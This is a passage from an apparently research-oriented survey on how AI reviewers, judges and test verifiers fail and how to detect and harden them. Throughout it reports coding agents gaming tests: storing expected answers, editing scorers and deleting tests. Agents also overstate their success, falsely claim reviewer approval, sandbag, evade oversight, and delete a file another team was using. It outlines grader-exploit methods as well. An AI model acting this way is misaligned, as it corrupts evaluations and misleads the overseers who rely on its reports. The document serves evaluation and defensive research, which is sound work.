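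Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The most highly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with the best judge from each family was worth only 1.93 votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, but Kohli's panel had only two such pairs, too few to measure the effect well. The 2025 study also found higher correlation among more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

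Some of the measured correlation may come from the labels. If a label is wrong or debatable, good judges will all appear to err on that item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made mistakes in the same places, and lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause. But in Kohli's data, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli did not test code review, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

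### The same model with better evidence

A reviewer can catch mistakes that it shares with the author if it has evidence that contradicts them. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same model as author and reviewer. The tasks involved reports, spreadsheets and code, and the model attempted each one ten times. The reviewer could open the source files, recompute figures and run code, but it never saw the reference answers or grading rubrics.

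VeriHarness splits the review into two investigations, each in its own context. One looks for claims on which the attempts disagree and checks which version the files support. The other tries to disprove claims that all the attempts share. VeriHarness then uses a third context to choose the best attempt and list corrections.

In the paper's example, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts give 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million, so a vote would choose 100 million dollars. The first investigation shows that this figure came from a draft that the final report replaced. The second shows that the amounts are in euros, which all three attempts got wrong.

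The table gives average scores over five benchmarks:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Reviewer with file access only, choosing an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best possible choice of attempt | 62.7 | 63.1 |

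The full system scored 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini and 6.4 points higher with Claude. File access alone accounted for about half of the gain from choosing an attempt. The rest came from the procedure and a library of human-written checks, such as whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. In a separate test on two benchmarks, replacing an empty library with checks learned from graded failures raised scores on new tasks by 11.0 and 5.7 points.

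The reviewer had more trouble without disagreement between attempts to guide it. On one benchmark, 34% of the values that all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on were wrong. Choosing among attempts gained 6.1 points on tasks where they disagreed, but only 0.6 points where they all gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, the reviewer had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

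### One model to find errors, another to judge them

A reviewer asked to find every possible error will raise some baseless or trivial objections. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates finding errors from judging them. Its system, OSVerify, was designed for problems where correct solutions are rare and experts have little time to review candidates.

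In OSVerify, the proposer reads the whole solution, then splits it into smaller parts and looks for errors in each. The validator receives the full solution and one proposed error at a time, and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious. It does this 16 times for each proposed error. OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a set threshold.

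The validator has to be accurate because accepting a single baseless objection can lead it to reject a correct solution. If the proposer raises ten baseless objections and the validator has an independent 1% chance of accepting each, it will reject a correct solution almost 10% of the time.

On research-level problems, the same model was much better at judging specific objections than whole proofs, with an AUC of 0.90 on proposed errors and 0.68 on complete solutions. Across three sets of mathematical proofs, OSVerify left 46% fewer wrong solutions for people to review than repeated voting did, when both methods rejected no more than 5% of correct solutions. Training the validator increased the reduction to 57%. Nie and colleagues chose each method's threshold on the same solutions they reported results for, so the 5% limit may not hold on new solutions.

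In a separate trial with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

OSVerify gives its two components opposing jobs, but its results don't show that opposition itself helps, because dividing the work also makes each judgment narrower. Studies of debate, in which models argue for different answers, give little reason to expect much from opposition. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) cites research in which a simple vote over the debaters' first answers produced most of the benefit. Other studies it reviews found that debate had no advantage over repeated sampling, or a small and uncertain one.

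Their own experiment compared a panel with assigned roles to asking one model repeatedly. A small model judged 300 factual claims from a fixed set of evidence and got 186 right. Having it vote five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised this to 196. In the panel, two roles proposed evidence, code checked the quotations, and an auditor judged each finding without knowing which side had proposed it. Replacing the single judge's verdicts with the panel's gave 195 correct verdicts, at a similar cost to the five votes. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the panel more accurate or more independent of the original judge.

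### Hard problems and strong authors

How much a review helps also depends on how hard the task is and how strong both models are. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The reviewers recognized correct answers more reliably on easier problems. One likely reason is that they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct work that disagreed with their own wrong solution.

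Whether the reviewers caught wrong answers depended much more on which model wrote them. In this study's result mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate rose from 32% when it reviewed mathematics by Llama-3.1-8B to 83% when it reviewed work by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas a strong model's wrong solution can follow consistently from one early mistake.

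Review helped weaker models most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o's reviews reduced the gap between a smaller and a larger Gemma model from 10.3 points to 2.5. A stronger reviewer helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard problems, and on work by strong models, GPT-4o added little more than a 7-billion-parameter reviewer did, and neither helped much. These reviewers could only read the answers, so these limits may not apply to a reviewer that can run code or consult sources.

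### Good comments, worse code

Acting on a reviewer's comments can do harm even when the comments are valid. In April 2026, Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* described a test on SWE-bench Pro in which one agent wrote a patch, another reviewed it and a third revised it. The average score did not change significantly.

Imbue, an AI company, then took 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight of them, usually to ask for more tests, and one of the 15 failed after the third agent's changes. In another example, a reviewer asked only for new tests for a correct fix to color handling. The agent added them but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which broke an existing test. It dismissed the failure as unrelated and submitted the code.

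The damage depended on which model made the changes and how much of the review it saw. Claude Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it saw the full review comments and 19 when it saw only a summary. Claude Opus, a stronger model, changed 11 lines with the full comments and 9 with the summary. Allowing Sonnet to skip any issue it wasn't confident about eliminated the severe failures. One broken patch out of 15 is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows why developers should measure the final code as well as the quality of the comments.

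### Which kind of independence matters most

The strongest support is for giving a second reviewer independent evidence. VeriHarness improved results on all five benchmarks without changing the model, and evidence from outside the model can expose a mistake that every reviewer would otherwise share. But access to files is not enough if the reviewer doesn't know where to look.

The next option is to run the review in a separate context. This removes a measurable bias and takes few extra resources, but its effect on the number of errors found is uncertain. A different model is also worth trying, particularly for mathematics, as long as it catches errors the first reviewer misses. A model from another company won't necessarily do that.

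The case for independent incentives is the weakest, partly because few studies test them. Most debate experiments only instruct models to disagree, rather than training a reviewer with rewards for finding real faults. No study here varied evidence, context, model and incentive on the same tasks, so this ranking could differ for a particular kind of work.

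## How can an overfitted verifier be detected?

An overfitted verifier does well on the cases its developers used to build it, so they need other evidence to detect the problem. They can label new outputs by hand, generate altered solutions, withhold some of the tests, set tasks that no honest agent can pass, or read the trajectories of runs that passed. Only labeling new outputs measures how often the verifier passes flawed work and rejects sound work on ordinary tasks. But a small sample will miss rare flaws, which can do a lot of damage once a system optimizes against the verifier. The other methods target specific kinds of flaw and reveal less about how often those flaws matter.

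### Labeling new outputs

In the most direct test, developers ask qualified people to judge a sample of recent outputs, then compare those judgments with the verifier's. The comparison gives the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. If either rate is clearly higher than on the cases used to build the verifier, the verifier has overfitted.

Accuracy alone may not reveal that a verifier is useless. In the banking study by Dücker and colleagues, agents met 66.3% of the 2,464 criteria, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be 66.3% accurate without finding any faults. The researchers therefore scored graders on how well they identified unmet criteria, a measure on which that grader would score zero.

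Reporting only how often a verifier passes wrong work is misleading, because a verifier that rejects everything would look perfect. On the *VerifierBench* tasks that check an agent's actions or the resulting state, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers passed none of the deliberate attacks but accepted only 23.0% of correct solutions.

Small samples also make verifiers look better than they are. Suppose a verifier rejects all 50 wrong outputs in a sample. If it really passes 6% of wrong outputs, it would still have a 4.5% chance of getting through the sample without a mistake, so the test can't rule out a rate of about 6%. In general, after $n$ wrong outputs and no false positives, the highest false positive rate $f$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is given by

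$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a false-pass rate above 1% takes about 300 wrong outputs, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the agent is right 80% of the time, people have to label about 250 outputs to find 50 wrong ones.

Passing 6% of wrong work can leave a large share of the accepted work flawed. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 200 of them correct, a verifier that passes 90% of correct work and 6% of wrong work would accept 180 correct outputs and 48 wrong ones, so about 21% of the accepted work would be flawed.

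Showing that a verifier has overfitted is even harder, because it requires comparing two uncertain error rates. Suppose the verifier passes none of the 50 wrong outputs used to build it and three of 50 new ones. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because if the verifier were equally good on both sets, three mistakes would still all fall in the same set about 24% of the time. If it passed six of the new outputs instead, that chance would be under 3%.

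These calculations assume that the sample resembles the work the verifier will judge later. An agent's work can become less like the sample during training, as happened with the agent trained against the ARE Verifier.

### Auditing the verifier and its test cases together

When developers test a verifier on constructed solutions, as the *Veritas* team did, the solutions themselves can be mislabeled. *VerifierBench* therefore audits the verifier and its test cases together, with a procedure called Verifier4Verifier. It needs a verifier that developers can run repeatedly from the same starting state, and it consists of six checks:

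| Check | What the auditor does | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the verifier on every case and compares the verdict with the intended label | A faulty verifier or a mislabeled case |
| Repeatability | Runs the same case again from the same state | Verdicts that change by chance |
| Provenance | Links each verdict to the exact case and verifier version | Results left over from an older version |
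| Input-label consistency | Looks for cases that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels | A distinction the verifier has no way to make |
| Trivial baselines | Confirms that the cases would expose a verifier that passes everything, rejects everything or passes only the reference solution | A set of cases too weak to catch a useless verifier |
| Mutation testing | Changes one check in the verifier and confirms that a verdict changes | A check that none of the cases exercises |

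In the extreme case of overfitting, a verifier passes only the reference solution. To detect this, an auditor needs to test the verifier on correct solutions that differ from the reference. Mutation testing finds gaps in the cases used to test the verifier. For example, if an auditor removes the null-password check from a login verifier and no verdict changes, none of the cases depends on that check.

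After the audit, the researchers excluded 45 of their 267 initial tasks because the original graders had confirmed defects. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because a script that reads test results counted skipped tests as passes. Another five came from BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, where the answer keys conflicted with the rules for default arguments. The last three were SWE-bench tasks whose graders misread test results or mishandled empty reports.

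One shared bug therefore accounts for most of the exclusions, so the 45 faulty tasks don't represent 45 separate mistakes. The count may also miss some errors. When a grader and a label disagreed, the researchers checked the task's requirements to decide which was wrong. But a grader and a label that agreed could both be wrong, for example if the person who wrote the cases misread the task in the same way as the person who wrote the grader.

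### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating many unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies it to verifiers. The system starts with tasks that have known answers, alters the responses in various ways, and checks each one with a loose verifier and a stricter one. A response that the loose verifier passes and the stricter one rejects may be a false positive.

For example, if the correct answer to a problem is 12, an altered response might mention 12 in its working and then give 15 as the final answer. A verifier that accepts the first matching number will pass this response.

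The study first tried fuzzing on verifiers with planted bugs. These verifiers passed 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions passed none. The results show that fuzzing can find such bugs, but not how common they are in practice.

Fuzzing can also show which repairs matter. The loosest tool-call verifier in this part of the study checked only that the required fields were present, and it passed 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and checking the argument values reduced it to 187. Three more checks, for extra fields, duplicate fields and stray text, brought it to zero.

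The results for existing software are harder to interpret. An open-source checker called math-verify passed 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the correct value in the text but no marked final answer. Passing them is a fault only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter checker passed none of the 60 and accepted all 40 correct answers in the set, but it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls it received, but it couldn't parse any of them. Correct calls would have revealed the problem, but the set contained none.

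The strict verifier only approximates the intended judgment. Fuzzing will miss any flaw that both verifiers overlook, and if the strict verifier is too strict, some of the reported false positives will be good work. People therefore have to read the outputs on which the verifiers disagree, though these are usually far fewer than all the outputs.

Fuzzing can also test for false negatives by rewriting correct answers in equivalent forms. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, a false positive that problems with small answers would never expose.

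The equivalent for an AI judge is to submit responses with no useful content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. In one study in the survey, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. Another study searched for text that each judge would wrongly accept and got false positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic phrases produced rates of at most 58%.

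### Withholding some of the tests

When an agent can see the tests, developers can withhold some and compare its results on the visible and withheld tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) did this in *EVILGENIE* with 154 hard programming-contest problems. Three coding agents could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

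Fourteen submissions passed every visible test and then failed at least one withheld test. Seven were written to fit the visible tests, for example by storing the expected answers. Three used a shortcut that worked on many inputs but did not solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case.

Gabor and colleagues were looking for cheating, so they count the honest attempts as false alarms. For someone testing the verifier, all 14 are useful, because the visible tests passed work that didn't meet all the requirements.

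In three cases, Claude Code submitted a shortcut that passed both the visible and the withheld tests, because the problem's whole test suite covered too narrow a range of inputs. Tests withheld at random can reveal that a program fits particular cases, but they miss any inputs that the full suite misses. Finding those gaps requires new tests from another source, like the ones UTBoost generated for SWE-bench.

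The study also flagged any change to the test files, which requires only comparing them before and after the run. This check revealed little. Gemini CLI edited the test script once and deleted it five times, but its program was correct in all six runs. The check also can't detect when a program stores the expected answers, because that doesn't change the test files.

### Renaming the objects in a task

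A correct solution should still work if the task changes in a way that doesn't matter. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, based a test on this idea using logic puzzles. In each puzzle, a model reads descriptions of trains and has to find the rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

The usual verifier checks only whether the answer sorts the listed trains correctly, so a model can pass without finding any rule by listing the eastbound trains by name. The researchers therefore ran each answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars had new names but the same colors and other features. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist.

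The method needs only one answer from the model, with no human labels or access to the model's reasoning. It found 0 shortcuts by GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 produced no shortcuts on the same puzzles. Some of GPT-5's answers looked like general rules but were lists of particular cars, which a person skimming them might not notice.

The gap between the two scores can also serve as a warning during training. When Helff and colleagues trained a model against the usual verifier, its scores on the original and renamed puzzles began to diverge partway through training, and the gap kept growing. Gupta and Joshi put the start of the divergence at about step 250.

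Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. Suppose the correct rule in a puzzle is that a train goes east if it has a red car, but every eastbound train also has a short car and no westbound train does. A model that answers "a train goes east if it has a short car" will pass both the original and renamed puzzles, because renaming leaves the trains' features unchanged. Exposing the mistake would require new trains. The method also requires an answer that a program can run on the altered task, and the researchers tested it only on these train puzzles.

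### Setting tasks that no honest agent can pass

Developers can do without labels by setting tasks where every pass is a false positive. In *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In some tasks they changed one expected result, so that a function meant to return 4, for example, had to return 5 to pass. In others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests.

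A language model wrote the changes, so the researchers needed to confirm that the tasks were impossible. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the altered tests on the project's original fix and on an empty patch, and discarded any change that let either one pass. This removed 8.8% of the single-result changes and 3.4% of the contradictory ones.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. Its pass rate on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests fell from 92% with the loosest instructions to 1% with the strictest, which told the agent to stop and report a faulty test.

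These rates measure how readily an agent exploits a contradiction that the researchers created. They don't measure how often ordinary tests contain one, so a low rate isn't evidence that a verifier is sound. The tasks are more useful for testing the people or models that look for cheating, because they provide many runs that certainly passed wrongly.

More recent tests found that cheating rates differ widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google's newer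 Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%.

The 2025 and 2026 figures don't form a trend, because Gray Swan used different scenarios and a broader definition of cheating. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a file that another team was using. An average can also hide a serious weakness, since a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a single scenario in which the agent cheats 20% of the time.

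Questioning an agent is not a reliable way to find out whether its pass was genuine. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

### Reading transcripts with AI reviewers

The methods described so far test an agent's outputs, but its trajectory can show how it passed. There are usually too many trajectories to read by hand, so evaluators increasingly give them to AI reviewers. These reviewers need complete transcripts and, ideally, the intended solution to each task.

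CAISI, the US center that searched its own evaluation logs for cheating, recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much. For instance, its staff told reviewers to flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. They then read the flagged runs and narrowed the criteria, since it is easier to discard false alarms than to find a kind of cheating that the reviewer never flags. They kept the human labels to test later versions of the reviewer.

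Disagreements among several reviewer models showed where the criteria were unclear, and combining the models' scores reduced the effect of any one model's occasional mistakes. The reviewers also did better when given examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms. CAISI had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. It rewrote the rule to allow the download and forbid looking up analyses of the flaw.

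Published detection rates vary widely. In this table, a false alarm is an honest run that the reviewer wrongly flagged:

| Reviewer | Runs reviewed | Cheating caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, tested by Gabor and colleagues | Programming-contest problems | 83% | 1% |
| GPT-5, tested by METR | Longer software and research tasks | 83% | 4.6% |
| Reviewers tested by Zhong and colleagues | Impossible LiveCodeBench problems | 86–89% | – |
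| Reviewers tested by Zhong and colleagues | Impossible SWE-bench tasks | 42–65% | – |

The first figure is based on only 12 cases of cheating, of which GPT-5 missed two. Both were on problems whose tests were wrong, and the reviewer hadn't seen the tests. The much lower rates on SWE-bench suggest that reviewers have more trouble when the work spans many files.

A newer study, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, found better detection. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five models on transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had labeled misbehavior. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking as 98% and a ratio of 3,000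 false alarms to 2,000 real catches.

The 98% applies only to cheating that people had already recognized. In one example, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every submission as correct. All the models flagged that run. If an agent cheated so subtly that the human reviewers missed it, an AI reviewer that caught it would be marked as raising a false alarm. Researchers had also produced most of the sandbagging artificially, by instructing the models to do it and then deleting the instructions from the record.

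As with leak alarms, when cheating is rarer, a reviewer raises more false alarms for each real catch. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If agents cheat in 3% of 100,000 runs, the reviewer catches 2,940 cases and raises 4,850 false alarms, which is close to the ratio in the news summary. If agents cheat in 0.8% of runs, the rate Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, the reviewer catches 784 cases and raises 4,960 false alarms, more than six for every catch.

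Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers are not yet suitable where missing a case would be serious, but that they are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The estimate is simple if the reviewer's error rates are known. If it flags a share $q$ of all runs, catches a share $d$ of cheating runs and wrongly flags a share $a$ of honest ones, the share of runs that involve cheating is

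$$c = \frac{q-a}{d-a}$$

If a reviewer with the rates above flags 8% of runs, the estimated share of all runs in which agents cheated is about 3.2%. But if its false alarm rate on these transcripts is really 7%, the estimate falls to 1.1%. Evaluators therefore need to measure the reviewer's error rates on a labeled sample of the same kind of transcript, and the sample-size problem applies here too.

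Transcripts can also expose faults in a verifier when nobody has cheated. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes using Docent, a tool for searching transcripts, to find benchmark problems that were impossible to solve. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found serious cases of overstated success in about 2% of them, and of evading oversight in a similar share. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. A harness that relied on that claim would record an approval that the reviewer never gave.

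AI reviewers can be expensive and too trusting. METR spent about $400,000 on model use to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The judges that Andrade and colleagues studied made a similar mistake when they wrote justifications for failed runs. Transcript review can also miss a wrong pass if the agent did nothing suspicious, such as when a patch written in good faith fails on an untested input.

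### What to report about a verifier

Even a careful test of a verifier is of little use to others if they don't know which version was tested or what work the verifier judged. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that use a verifier as a training reward. Researchers would name the verifier, its version and its settings, and separately describe the grader they used for the final evaluation. The settings matter because they can change the share of correct answers a checker accepts by more than 40 percentage points, as the audit of mathematics checkers showed.

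Researchers would then report the verifier's error rates on the model's outputs from the start and end of training. This is the part of the protocol most likely to reveal overfitting, because a verifier can be accurate on the early outputs and fail on the later ones. The protocol also calls for testing separately how false positives and false negatives affect training, trying to fool any AI judge, and reporting the share of responses that the verifier couldn't process. That share would have shown that the apparently perfect result for jsonschema was misleading.

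During training, researchers can record a trusted score next to the reward so that readers can see whether the two diverge. They can report results for both the final model and the best one, since a model can peak and then get worse, and repeat the training run to show how much the results vary. They can also test more than one family of models, use benchmarks newer than the models, and publish the verifier's verdicts and code.

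The protocol allows researchers to report Youden's J instead of the two error rates. The two rates are more informative, since J doesn't show whether the verifier tends to pass wrong outputs or reject correct ones, but a margin of error is essential in either case. If a verifier makes five mistakes on 50 correct outputs and five on 50 wrong ones, its J is 0.8, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92.

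To show whether a verifier has overfitted, a report also needs the verifier's error rates on the cases used to build it, which the protocol doesn't request. Once developers use a batch of labeled outputs to repair the verifier, its outputs count among those cases, and the next test needs a new batch.

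## What makes verifiers harder to overfit, and at what cost?

Developers can make verifiers harder to overfit by basing verdicts on recorded results instead of the agent's account, attacking the verifier and repairing the flaws they find, letting fixed rules overrule an AI judge, or updating the checks as agents improve. These changes usually make the verifier reject more correct work. In one repaired benchmark, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%, and in another, the repaired grader at first rejected every honest attempt. Rejecting correct work is often less harmful than passing flawed work when an agent can try again, but not when the verdict counts toward a benchmark score.

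### Better evidence for the verifier's author

An agent that writes a verifier in advance faces three problems. It doesn't know what the verifier will be able to see, the task may leave out rules that matter, and there are no attempts to test the verifier on. *Veritas* extends OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, with one mechanism for each problem.

The first is an evidence header, which lists what the verifier will receive, such as the conversation and the database before and after the run. Every check must use evidence from this list. If comparing the two database states can show whether a requirement was met, the verifier must go by that comparison over the conversation, since an agent can claim to have canceled a booking without doing so. If no listed evidence bears on a requirement, the author has to leave it unchecked.

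Veritas supplies missing rules through a searchable library of 19,603 entries on finance, law, airlines and banking. For example, a refund may require the agent to get the customer's confirmation first and report back afterwards, even if the request mentions neither. The last mechanism is a set of nine authoring principles, which require the author to judge results rather than implementation details, fail any attempt that only claims success, and make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect work.

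One banking task shows the header's effect. The agent had to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. In one test attempt, the customer gave a date of birth, but the database contained no verification record. Plain OpenCode's verifier accepted the conversation as proof and passed the attempt, while Veritas's verifier rejected it.

*Veritas* measures agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

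$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A verifier that matches on 90% of attempts when chance would give 50% scores 0.8. A missing verdict counts as an error. With the same model behind every system, the results were:

| Benchmark | Best of seven rivals | Veritas |
|---|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench | 0.726 | 0.787 |
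| SWE-bench Verified | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas's lead on τ²-bench, 0.79 against 0.73, is uncertain because two runs of the best rival there, plain Claude Code, differed by 0.083, which is more than the lead. The researchers also designed the mechanisms using the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table. They added the two terminal benchmarks after the design was final, so the leads on those two are better evidence that the method works on new tasks. The advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, plain Codex did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks that had enough verifiers to compare.

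Extra information can make a verifier worse. On τ²-bench, the score fell to 0.726 without the evidence header, 0.472 without the rule library, and 0.250 without the authoring principles, compared with 0.563 for plain OpenCode. Removing the authoring principles lowered the score because the author wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

The library can also help by luck. In an airline task, plain Claude Code saw no bags on existing basic-economy reservations, concluded that the free allowance was zero, and rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the three mechanisms added, Claude Code found a rule giving silver members two free bags in economy and correctly guessed that basic economy allowed one. The rule came from another τ²-bench task and didn't cover basic economy.

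Even with the principles, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, although they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing. Rival verifiers accepted 30% to 42% of the reference solutions. Loosening a check can also let wrong answers pass. In a task about protein sequences, rival verifiers guessed the answer and rejected the correct one. Veritas's verifier accepted the correct answer because it checked only the format and whether each listed position held the right amino acid. It would also pass a wrong answer that met those two conditions, though none of the wrong attempts in the test met both.

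Better evidence helps AI judges too. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, using different judges as the reward. When the judge saw only code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. Training with a judge that watched recordings of scripted clicks in a live browser gave higher test scores and kept code length stable. The script fixes all the clicks in advance to save money, so this judge can't follow up on something unexpected.

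### Attacking graders and repairing them

Developers can search existing graders for weaknesses before agents find them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an automated auditor that reads a benchmark's code, lists its flaws and writes an attack that works through the normal evaluation. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. The team then alternated attacks and repairs on four benchmarks whose basic designs were sound. The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and two of the benchmarks, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds.

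A repaired grader is known to resist only the attacks already tried on it, so a harder test uses a stronger attacker that played no part in the repairs. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They first told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing them, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). A follow-up paper by an overlapping team gives 409 of 1,860 (22%). Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference probably comes from how the teams counted overlapping tasks. Both shares are rough, since the two counts for Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone are 13 and 47 of 89 tasks.

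Zhong and colleagues then repaired graders with a loop of three AI agents. A hacker looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The repair stands only if the solver passes. They ran the loop on Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired graders against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. To make up for the difference in strength, they let only the weaker hacker read the grader's code.

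On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the stronger model's attack success fell from 39% to 17%. When attacks were based on exploits that people had already described, success fell only from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Some of the lost passes may have been wrong work, but not all of them were. In a task about debugging a statistical model, one repair compared the program's internal calculations with a reference. This blocked faked results but also rejected valid solutions that had added a standard correction to the model.

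On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, the loop stopped every attack the researchers tried. Before the repairs, attacks based on published exploits had succeeded 62% of the time, and Gemini's own attacks 76%. But to save effort, the researchers had checked repairs against the reference solution instead of running a solver. The repaired grader blocked a standard submission method that the reference didn't use, and it rejected every honest attempt by both test models. The attack results alone would not have revealed this problem. The team showed the fixer some of the rejected honest attempts and had it relax two rules. Honest pass rates returned to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks still failed.

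The follow-up, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, made two changes. The grader now runs in its own workspace, which receives only the output files it needs. Each repair also has to survive a review of the change, a replay of known correct solutions and a fresh honest attempt. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

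| Grader | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded with the grader's code visible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to its own workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Repaired, with all three safeguards | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Repaired, without the safeguards | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Moving the grader to its own workspace stopped more than half of the ordinary attacks without losing any honest passes, the best tradeoff in the table. With the safeguards, the honest pass rate was 20 points higher, but about five more attacks per hundred succeeded. Replaying old solutions isn't enough by itself to check a repair. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions but blocked a file that a new, valid solution needed, and only the fresh attempt exposed the mistake. When Rajan tried to strengthen SWE-bench Verified, most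 of the new tests rejected the correct fix, which shows how easily repairs go wrong without such checks.

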